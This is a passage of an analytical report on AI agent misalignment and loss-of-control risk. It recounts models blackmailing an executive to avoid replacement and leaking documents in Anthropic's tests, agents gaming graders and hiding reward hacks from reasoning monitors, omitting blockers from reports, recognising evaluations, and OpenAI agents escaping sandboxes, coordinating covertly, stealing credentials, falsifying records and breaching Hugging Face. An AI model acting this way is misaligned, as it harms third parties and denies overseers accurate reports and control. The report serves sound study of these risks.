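One reason to be less reassured is that the measure compares separate attempts with one another, so it doesn't show whether an agent acts coherently within a single attempt. Suppose that an agent sabotages its work in a fraction *p* of its runs, and count sabotage as 1 and good work as 0. The average squared error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of the error, is 1 − *p*. An agent that carried out a well-planned sabotage in one run out of 100 would have an error-incoherence of 99 per cent. A company that ran the agent thousands of times a day would still have reason to worry, because such sabotage would happen many times daily.

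The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They say that if an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve and other errors shrink. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking and badly chosen goals more important.

Models may also get better at correcting themselves. Giving them a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, perhaps because they noticed more of their own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, stayed on course through many actions on ARC-AGI-3 once its software preserved its reasoning, though those results don't measure incoherence. The incoherence study provides strong evidence about the 2025 models it tested, but much weaker evidence about future models.

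Random failures can still be serious, but an agent that fails at random has no aim that would lead it to hide the damage or resist the people repairing it.

### Blackmail at a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether models pursue goals that nobody set. It placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated companies, where each could read and send emails without approval. In the main scenario, the model had a stated goal, such as promoting American industry. Company emails revealed that an executive was having an affair, and that he planned to change the company's direction and replace the model that afternoon.

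Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. In a third, which Anthropic conceded was extremely contrived, most models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

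Anthropic varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether the model faced replacement. When neither was true, no model blackmailed anyone or leaked documents. Either condition alone was enough to make some models do harm. Explicit instructions not to do these things reduced the rates, but not to zero.

The two conditions support different conclusions. A model that leaks documents because its employer has abandoned the assigned goal is pursuing that goal by unauthorised means. When only its replacement is at stake, a model that blackmails someone seems to be protecting its own operation, which nobody asked it to do. Omohundro predicted this, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that the model values its operation as a means to an end. It may have learned from its training data that characters in this position fight back.

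Anthropic attributes the behaviour to deliberate strategy, not confusion, in a summary that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints as survey material. The models' written reasoning supports this, since many acknowledged that blackmail was wrong and then weighed its advantages. But the plan required little foresight, because the emails supplied the threat, the secret and the deadline, and the model only had to connect them.

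### Contrived scenarios and role-play

An obvious objection is that the test doesn't resemble a real office. The researchers put a shutdown plan beside compromising information and gave the model few other ways to affect the outcome. A model may treat information placed so prominently as something it is supposed to use. Anthropic acknowledged this problem and said in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

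The control runs partly address this objection. In those runs, the affair was still in the emails but the models faced no conflict or threat, and none of them used it. The scenario could also matter even if it is rare. If companies ran agents ten million times a day and one run in a million involved a similar conflict, there would be ten such runs a day. The objection does show that 96 per cent is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone at work. That depends on how often such situations arise, which the experiment did not measure.

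Another possibility is that the models were role-playing. Their training data includes a lot of fiction about computers that refuse to be switched off, and a simulated company with a cheating executive resembles those stories. Anthropic looked for evidence of this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs when it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it said it was being tested. If it had been acting out a story it recognised as fiction, we would expect more blackmail in the runs where it said it was being tested.

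This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers did not control what the model concluded, and whatever led it to treat the scenario as real may also have led it to blackmail. A model can also play a character who believes the situation is real. Whether the model is playing a role or pursuing its own goal hardly matters to the executive, since an agent with access to email sends the same threat either way, but it matters more for prevention. If the behaviour comes from a role, developers may be able to change it by training the model on better examples, whereas a stable goal of self-preservation could survive such training and be harder to detect. Under either explanation, the low rate of blackmail in runs that the model identified as tests is a problem, because it suggests that a model can look safer than it is when it recognises an evaluation.

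### How models behaved in 2026

More recent tests use less theatrical situations. After a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed the limits of its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

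This is a large improvement, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models inevitably break more rules. But a model with no failures in 100 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

Independent results for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that followed, are mixed. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave it 37.6 per cent on the alignment part of a test of professional work, compared with 9.3 per cent for the previous leader, Claude Fable 5.2. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

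Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the model "pretty misaligned". He thinks it is good at producing what an automated grader will reward but poor at working out what the user wanted, so its projects often grow beyond the original request. Both complaints are compatible with OpenAI's test, because an agent can stay within its authorised target and still spend a week on work that nobody wanted. It would get a perfect score on a test that only checks for forbidden targets.

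## How capability, alignment and control problems worsen one another

An agent with an unwanted goal is a serious threat only if it has the skills to pursue that goal and nothing stops it. Two assessments in 2026 divided the danger in this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers agents' means (the harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

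The other breakdown comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio explains that people could lose control of an AI system if its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. The two breakdowns cover nearly the same factors, and generality, autonomy and planning affect those factors in different ways.

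| METR | UN panel | Question | Effect of the three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Capability | Could the agent do it? | Generality supplies more skills, and planning combines them |
| Motive | Goal | Would the agent try? | Planning can give a misaligned agent a reason to seek power |
| Opportunity | Environment | Would anything stop it? | Autonomy removes approvals, and planning helps an agent avoid the remaining safeguards |

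### Multiplying the factors

To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.2 chance that an agent has the skills for some disastrous act, a 0.1 chance that it would attempt the act and a 0.1 chance that the safeguards would fail. If the three are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500. If each factor doubles, the chance is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016, which is eight times as high.

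But the factors are not independent. The correct calculation is

P(disaster) = P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given means and motive)

Suppose that motive and opportunity still average 0.1 across all the agents a company might build, but that skilled agents are more likely to have both. Among agents with the means, 0.3 have the motive, and 0.4 of those would get past the safeguards. The chance of disaster is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, 12 times the simple product. Now suppose that skilled agents understand instructions better and the company guards them more closely, so that both figures are 0.05. The chance falls to 0.0005, a quarter of the simple product. The same three averages can therefore produce chances of disaster that differ by a factor of nearly 50.

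The dependence also affects which factor to work on. In the simple product, halving any factor halves the risk, so it makes sense to work on the one that is easiest to halve. This is often the environment, since companies already know how to restrict networks and permissions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a related complaint about the UN panel's first brief, which examines the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. They say the panel discusses the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment, when it was a failure of corporate and environmental oversight, and that this framing sidelines corporate liability.

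The panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It also doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. If that doubt is justified, better security is still worth having, but it would protect people less as agents improve, and developers couldn't rely on it to make up for bad goals. Tucker and colleagues' argument is stronger for the agents of 2026, which ordinary precautions can still do a lot to contain.

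### Skill that serves the wrong goal

The most direct link is that greater capability can make AI systems harder to control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal their actions. When an agent is too weak either to do a job or to cheat at it, its operator can see that it failed, whereas a stronger agent may produce work that only looks successful.

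METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws incidents of this kind from system cards (the safety reports developers publish with their models), private reports by companies and METR's own tests. It grades them on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to finish it. In some apparent successes on long tasks, the agent had cheated.

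This evidence also suggests a limit to the effect. If agents cheat when a task is too hard, a more skilled agent should have less reason to cheat on any given task. But people give better agents harder work, so these agents may spend just as much time near the edge of their ability. Their cheating would also be more sophisticated, because it would draw on the same skills as the work.

### Evaluation awareness

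Capability can also make misalignment harder to measure. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. This recognition relies on useful skills, such as noticing that a company's emails are oddly tidy or that a deadline is too convenient, so a developer can't easily remove those skills.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives a recent example. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The two models may therefore behave differently despite their similar scores.

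Suppose two models each misbehave in 2 per cent of test runs, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 20 per cent of tests, all its misbehaviour falls in the other 80 per cent, so it misbehaves in 2.5 per cent of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests. If the newer model recognises 80 per cent of tests, that rate is 10 per cent. Although both models have the same test score, the newer one would be four times as likely to misbehave in ordinary use.

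These figures are invented, and no one has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra differs from its predecessor in this way. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to compare runs in which it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. Anthropic did this and found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it judged the scenario real. Researchers would still miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

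Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra already did this. He expects evaluations to become more misleading and models to face harder challenges, so he reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. His conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the scores could also be similar because the models are. But as models become better at recognising tests, a steady score becomes weaker evidence of steady behaviour, so a developer who claims steady behaviour needs other evidence too.

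### Training that hides a fault

If developers notice a fault and train the model to stop, whether this works depends on what the training penalises. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 on a coding task if its program passes the tests. An honest attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average, while a shortcut that games the tests always earns 1. The developers then subtract 0.7 whenever the model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut that the model discusses openly now earns only 0.3, less than honest work, but one that it doesn't mention still earns 1, so training will favour silent cheating over both open cheating and honest work.

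*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61 per cent over the course of training, while the features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

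If the number of hacks grew by 26 per cent along with those features, then roughly 126 hacks occurred at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who judged progress by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

Google's comparison with a similar run supports this explanation. In that run, the scoring process could no longer see the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate throughout. The evidence is still limited, because the main run was small and not part of any production model. Nearly two-thirds of the hacks also remained visible at the end. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

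Other faults of this kind could go unnoticed because no test for them exists. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because there was no benchmark for that ability yet.

Weak control during training can also worsen a model's goals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that assigns its reward, as one of the behaviours that training can produce. If an agent gains access to the grading software during training and raises its own score, the training algorithm reinforces whatever led to that score, including the search for a way in. A security lapse that would have been a single incident in a finished product therefore changes what the model learns.

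Researchers do not yet know how strong such pressures are. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo observes that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. This is true of much of the debate over whether training removes a fault or conceals it, and Google's figures are valuable partly because they are measurements.

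### Relying on agents

As agents improve, people give them more work, including checks on AI systems that people used to do themselves. METR found in early 2026 that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

Anyone who delegates that much has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, a problem it covers under the heading "Blocker Deception". Suppose an agent running a set of safety checks skips one because a file it needs is missing, then reports only that the others passed. An engineer who used to run the checks by hand might notice the gap, but one who joined after agents took over may not know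 that the missing check exists.

Reliance also makes an agent harder to stop, which can weaken human control even when the off switch works perfectly. A company that uses agents for a few side projects can switch them off for a week with little disruption. If agents write most of its code, a week's pause stops most of its software development, so managers will want strong evidence of a problem before they order one.

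The stakes are higher when the work is AI development. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. If such a model helps to build its successors, or the tests for them, an undetected fault could affect later models as well as the current task. Mowshowitz writes that great intelligence and a poor grasp of what users want are a "nightmare combination" at this stage of AI development.

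This part of the argument has less evidence than the others. METR documented how much work agents do, but not whether engineers have become worse at checking it. People often use powerful tools without losing the ability to judge the results, and a reviewer with a good AI assistant may find more errors than one working alone.

### Effects that reduce the risk

Greater capability can also improve alignment. The clearest example is that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's test for this behaviour. OpenAI presents this as one sign that the model broadly understands users' intentions better, which should also prevent some accidents.

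Developers can also respond to greater capability with stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to the GPT-6.2 models and strengthened its internal security against misaligned behaviour. In METR's terms, the company tried to reduce the models' opportunity because their means had increased. If companies always did this in time, opportunity would fall as means rose, and the simple product of the factors would overstate the risk.

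Hard tasks can make some agents easier to oversee. METR found that the most advanced models in early 2026 depended on written reasoning for such tasks, because their design gave them no other way to carry out long chains of reasoning. A complicated plan would therefore probably leave a written record. METR concluded that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, and companies' monitoring systems had already caught many instances of harmful behaviour. This advantage may not last. Google's accident shows how training can make the record less complete, and OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra harder to monitor through its reasoning in some tests.

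AI can also help with oversight, for example by reading more logs than any human team could or, as in Anthropic's experiment, by devising training methods that reduce deception. This help is most valuable when the overseeing model does not share the faults of the agent it checks. If a company uses copies of one model as both agent and overseer, a fault that spreads across domains could leave both with the same weakness.

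No test result can be reassuring if evaluators treat a failure as evidence of misalignment and a pass as evidence that the model knew it was being tested. They can avoid this problem by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as records of what agents do in real work. A fall in serious incidents among closely monitored agents would be good evidence of improvement, though weaker evidence about harms that the monitoring misses.

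### METR's assessment of four companies

The *Frontier Risk Report* used evidence of this kind. It examined the agents that developers use internally, which may be more capable than their public models and work close to the systems that build new ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR assessed each company as a whole, rather than a single model at release, so that it could repeat the assessment periodically.

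METR studied whether agents could start a rogue deployment and how well such a deployment could withstand security measures. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined means, motive and opportunity in turn.

METR assessed agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It found that agents did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating adversaries than at software projects whose results were easy to check. Its assessment of motive relied mainly on incidents and the incentives that training creates. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment, which would presumably include Anthropic's blackmail experiment. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken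 egregious action to gain long-term power. The motive it found was a willingness to cheat or overreach to complete a task, which is a weaker basis for a rogue deployment than the power-seeking in Omohundro's argument. On opportunity, METR found that monitoring was useful but varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. "Plausibly" is a judgment, not an estimate of probability, but the breakdown does show that agents already had some motive and opportunity, and that they were held back largely by poor strategy and stealth.

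The process had weaknesses, most of which METR describes itself. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public being told, so readers can't know whether another company started and left. Participants could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the final report. These weaknesses still give reason to suspect that the report is somewhat kinder to the companies than a compulsory inspection would have been, which makes its conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible more credible.

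The finding also won't stay current for long. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. In the month the assessment ended, leading models failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games, but by November the best models did well. This gain shows how quickly one part of strategic planning can improve, and poor strategy was among the main limits on what agents could do in March. It doesn't show that agents have become stealthier, because the games have no opponent to deceive or evade.

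## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

Within four months of METR's assessment, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, were attacking Hugging Face without anyone's knowledge. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations left their assigned tasks, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into both companies' systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no human directed the individual steps.

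### From a note to an attack

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. Many of these sandboxes shared one internal server, from which agents could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a protein database file it could not get. It left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used shared information to reach the internet.

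On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its evaluations on 7 July. The main one was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could read it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers at METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that more than 50 agents joined this new message board within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging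 Face. OpenAI has confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. During the incident, agents broke into systems at several organisations, and some falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

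### Why the agents attacked

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Early reports assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of their later work went into making the cheating look legitimate.

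OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds in a post with the same title that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Their target was grading software. That makes the motive less sinister than a bid for power, but Hugging Face was still attacked.

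### Damage and discovery

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and limited internal data. The attack then slowed, apparently by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and every agent that METR's analysis identified as a leading coordinator had stopped by then. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

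Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, still unaware that its agents were responsible, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own networks and were progressing toward full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly a day later. It reports no effect on its customers' data.

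Staff had earlier chances to stop the incident. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When the server crashed a week later, the leaders handling the outage did not know what the messages meant.

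### What each property contributed

Hacking was the skill under test, so the break-ins are weak evidence about generality. Breadth mattered more in the surrounding work, where the same agents read a research paper, inferred how a scoring system might work, invented conventions for addressing and sorting messages, and talked other agents into helping. The habit of leaving notes also began outside cybersecurity, with the protein file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this habit to training in which agents on a shared task were allowed to communicate. A useful skill had spread to settings where it was unwanted, much as faults spread in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

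Because the agents worked autonomously, they had time to keep trying. Nearly three days passed between the first message on the main board and the first code that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, and a person reading the board could have intervened at any point. OpenAI also found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the activity. Some tried increasingly risky approaches as they kept working on tasks they couldn't solve, whereas in a short run they would simply have failed the task.

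The agents shared the planning, which was unusual. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of another that had the same task. It divided the search for a way to fool the scorer into several lines of work, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have reached.

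A calculation with invented numbers shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a working password. If they work in isolation, on average about one agent will find one, and the rest will have nothing. If they share a message board, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds and all 1,200 get the password. Something similar happened on 10 July, when one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件* (尚, 2026), a Chinese news report on the UN panel's brief, includes the panel's warning that planning and coordination between agents increase the damage further.

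The agents were also bad strategists in some ways. They spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and never found a general way to fool the scorer. They interfered with one another's work, and at least one group ignored requests to pause. This fits METR's finding from the spring that agents were much worse at strategic judgment than at software work.

The agents also did not seek power in the full sense that Carlsmith describes. OpenAI says some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a modest instrumental goal, but they pursued it for the sake of a test score. When Hugging Face revoked their access, the agents that METR quotes either waited or reported the loss to the board.

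Peer pressure also had some influence. One agent paused after noting in its written reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But refusals did little to contain the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

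### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

The agents started looking for a way to cheat in large part because of their tasks, not because of the three properties. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents had no safe way to report that a task was broken, and their training had rarely taught them to give up.

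OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools had become more common as the run went on, as had unauthorised messages between agents. The training process had reinforced some of this behaviour.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and the software that monitors models' written reasoning, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the incident, it tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

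Isolation was also weak. Thousands of supposedly separate agents shared one login on a server that could reach the internet, so the first message board required no hacking.

### An early warning or a failure of containment

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The UN panel treats it as an unusually clear warning of one way people could lose control of AI, through capable agents with misaligned goals. The panel sees its three risk factors combining in a real system, and argues that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

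Tucker and colleagues reply that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the panel chose a case involving an agent and treated an ordinary failure of secure design as a new kind of risk. The company's liability would be reason enough to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe. The security company Recorded Future takes a similar position in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

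OpenAI created the conditions for the incident, but METR found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw. Agents that worked around this instruction for days were misaligned in the ordinary sense, whoever was to blame.

The available tests suggest that weak safeguards and the model's behavior both contributed to the incident. OpenAI's comparison with ChatGPT's setup indicates that better safeguards alone could have prevented most of the harm. In OpenAI's later test of whether models exceed their assignments, GPT-5.6 Sol often did so and GPT-6 Astra never did, so a better-behaved model might have stayed within its assignment even in a poorly guarded environment. OpenAI ran both tests after it knew what to look for, so neither shows what would prevent a different kind of incident.

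Part of the dispute is about language. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures more important issues. Tucker and colleagues also object to words such as "lying", arguing that nobody should read intentions into an agent's written reasoning because it reflects only what text is plausible given the agent's training and context. The panel states in its brief that it uses words like "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues think the panel forgets this when it describes agents as willingly making sacrifices for the group.

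This matters because the account of motive rests heavily on the agents' written reasoning, though their actions also support it. After they had the flags, they kept working for days on ways to disguise how they got them, which would make little sense if their goal was to get the answers.

Whether the agents were "rogue" also depends on the definition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) uses the word because the agents entered another company's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. It adds that they never copied their weights off OpenAI's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's stricter definition, which reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard the agents were only misbehaving, since OpenAI could switch them off as soon as it knew what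 they were doing, though it took a week to find out.

### What the investigators could not examine

METR and Redwood had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's planned remedies and the effectiveness of its safeguards were also out of scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that this was not a full investigation of root causes. Advocacy groups have asked for a federal investigation.

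Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators a lot of material, including about 1,300 unedited records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without the report noting it. The investigators accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

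They needed that access because the records were far too long for three people to read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an action was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

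### Why one incident gives no probability

Estimating how often such breaches happen requires knowing how many comparable evaluations took place, but neither the panel nor METR counted the ones that ended without a breach, or could count the breaches that nobody noticed. Even with a known total, a single case would give only an imprecise estimate. If a company had run 100 similar evaluations and one had gone wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent. The 700 attackers aren't 700 independent cases, because they read the same messages and copied one another.

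Moody describes another incident, in which an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute created fake identities to get malicious code into a public software project. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of less serious cases across the major companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Such logs could eventually help estimate how often agents act outside their assignments under given conditions.

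The incident does not directly show how likely a severe loss of control is, because such a loss would require further steps that these agents didn't take. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declines to estimate that probability or to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

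## Routes from the combination to catastrophe, and how likely they are

The attack on Hugging Face ended when the company locked the agents out, and both companies are still in business. In this debate, a catastrophe usually means something that people can't recover from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Under permanent disempowerment, people may live in comfort but no longer have a realistic way to change where their societies are heading.

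Anyone who predicts one of these outcomes has to explain how the harm starts, how it spreads, why nobody stops it and why nobody can repair the damage afterwards. A worldwide disruption needn't bring down civilisation, and a collapse needn't kill everyone, because people live in many places and some depend far less on infrastructure than others. Researchers have described four main routes to catastrophe, which depend on generality, autonomy and planning to very different degrees.

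### Misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* works out this route in the most detail, breaking it into six premises about systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
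|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
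| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the difficulty of alignment reflects reasons for both higher and lower estimates. He expects a fully aligned system of this kind to be very hard to build. A system might also pretend to be aligned, and some developers might use a system they know to be risky because it is profitable or because their rivals are doing the same. But a developer only needs a system that won't seek power in the situations it meets, and training strongly against visible power-seeking may help a lot with that. Ordinary testing should also catch many problems.

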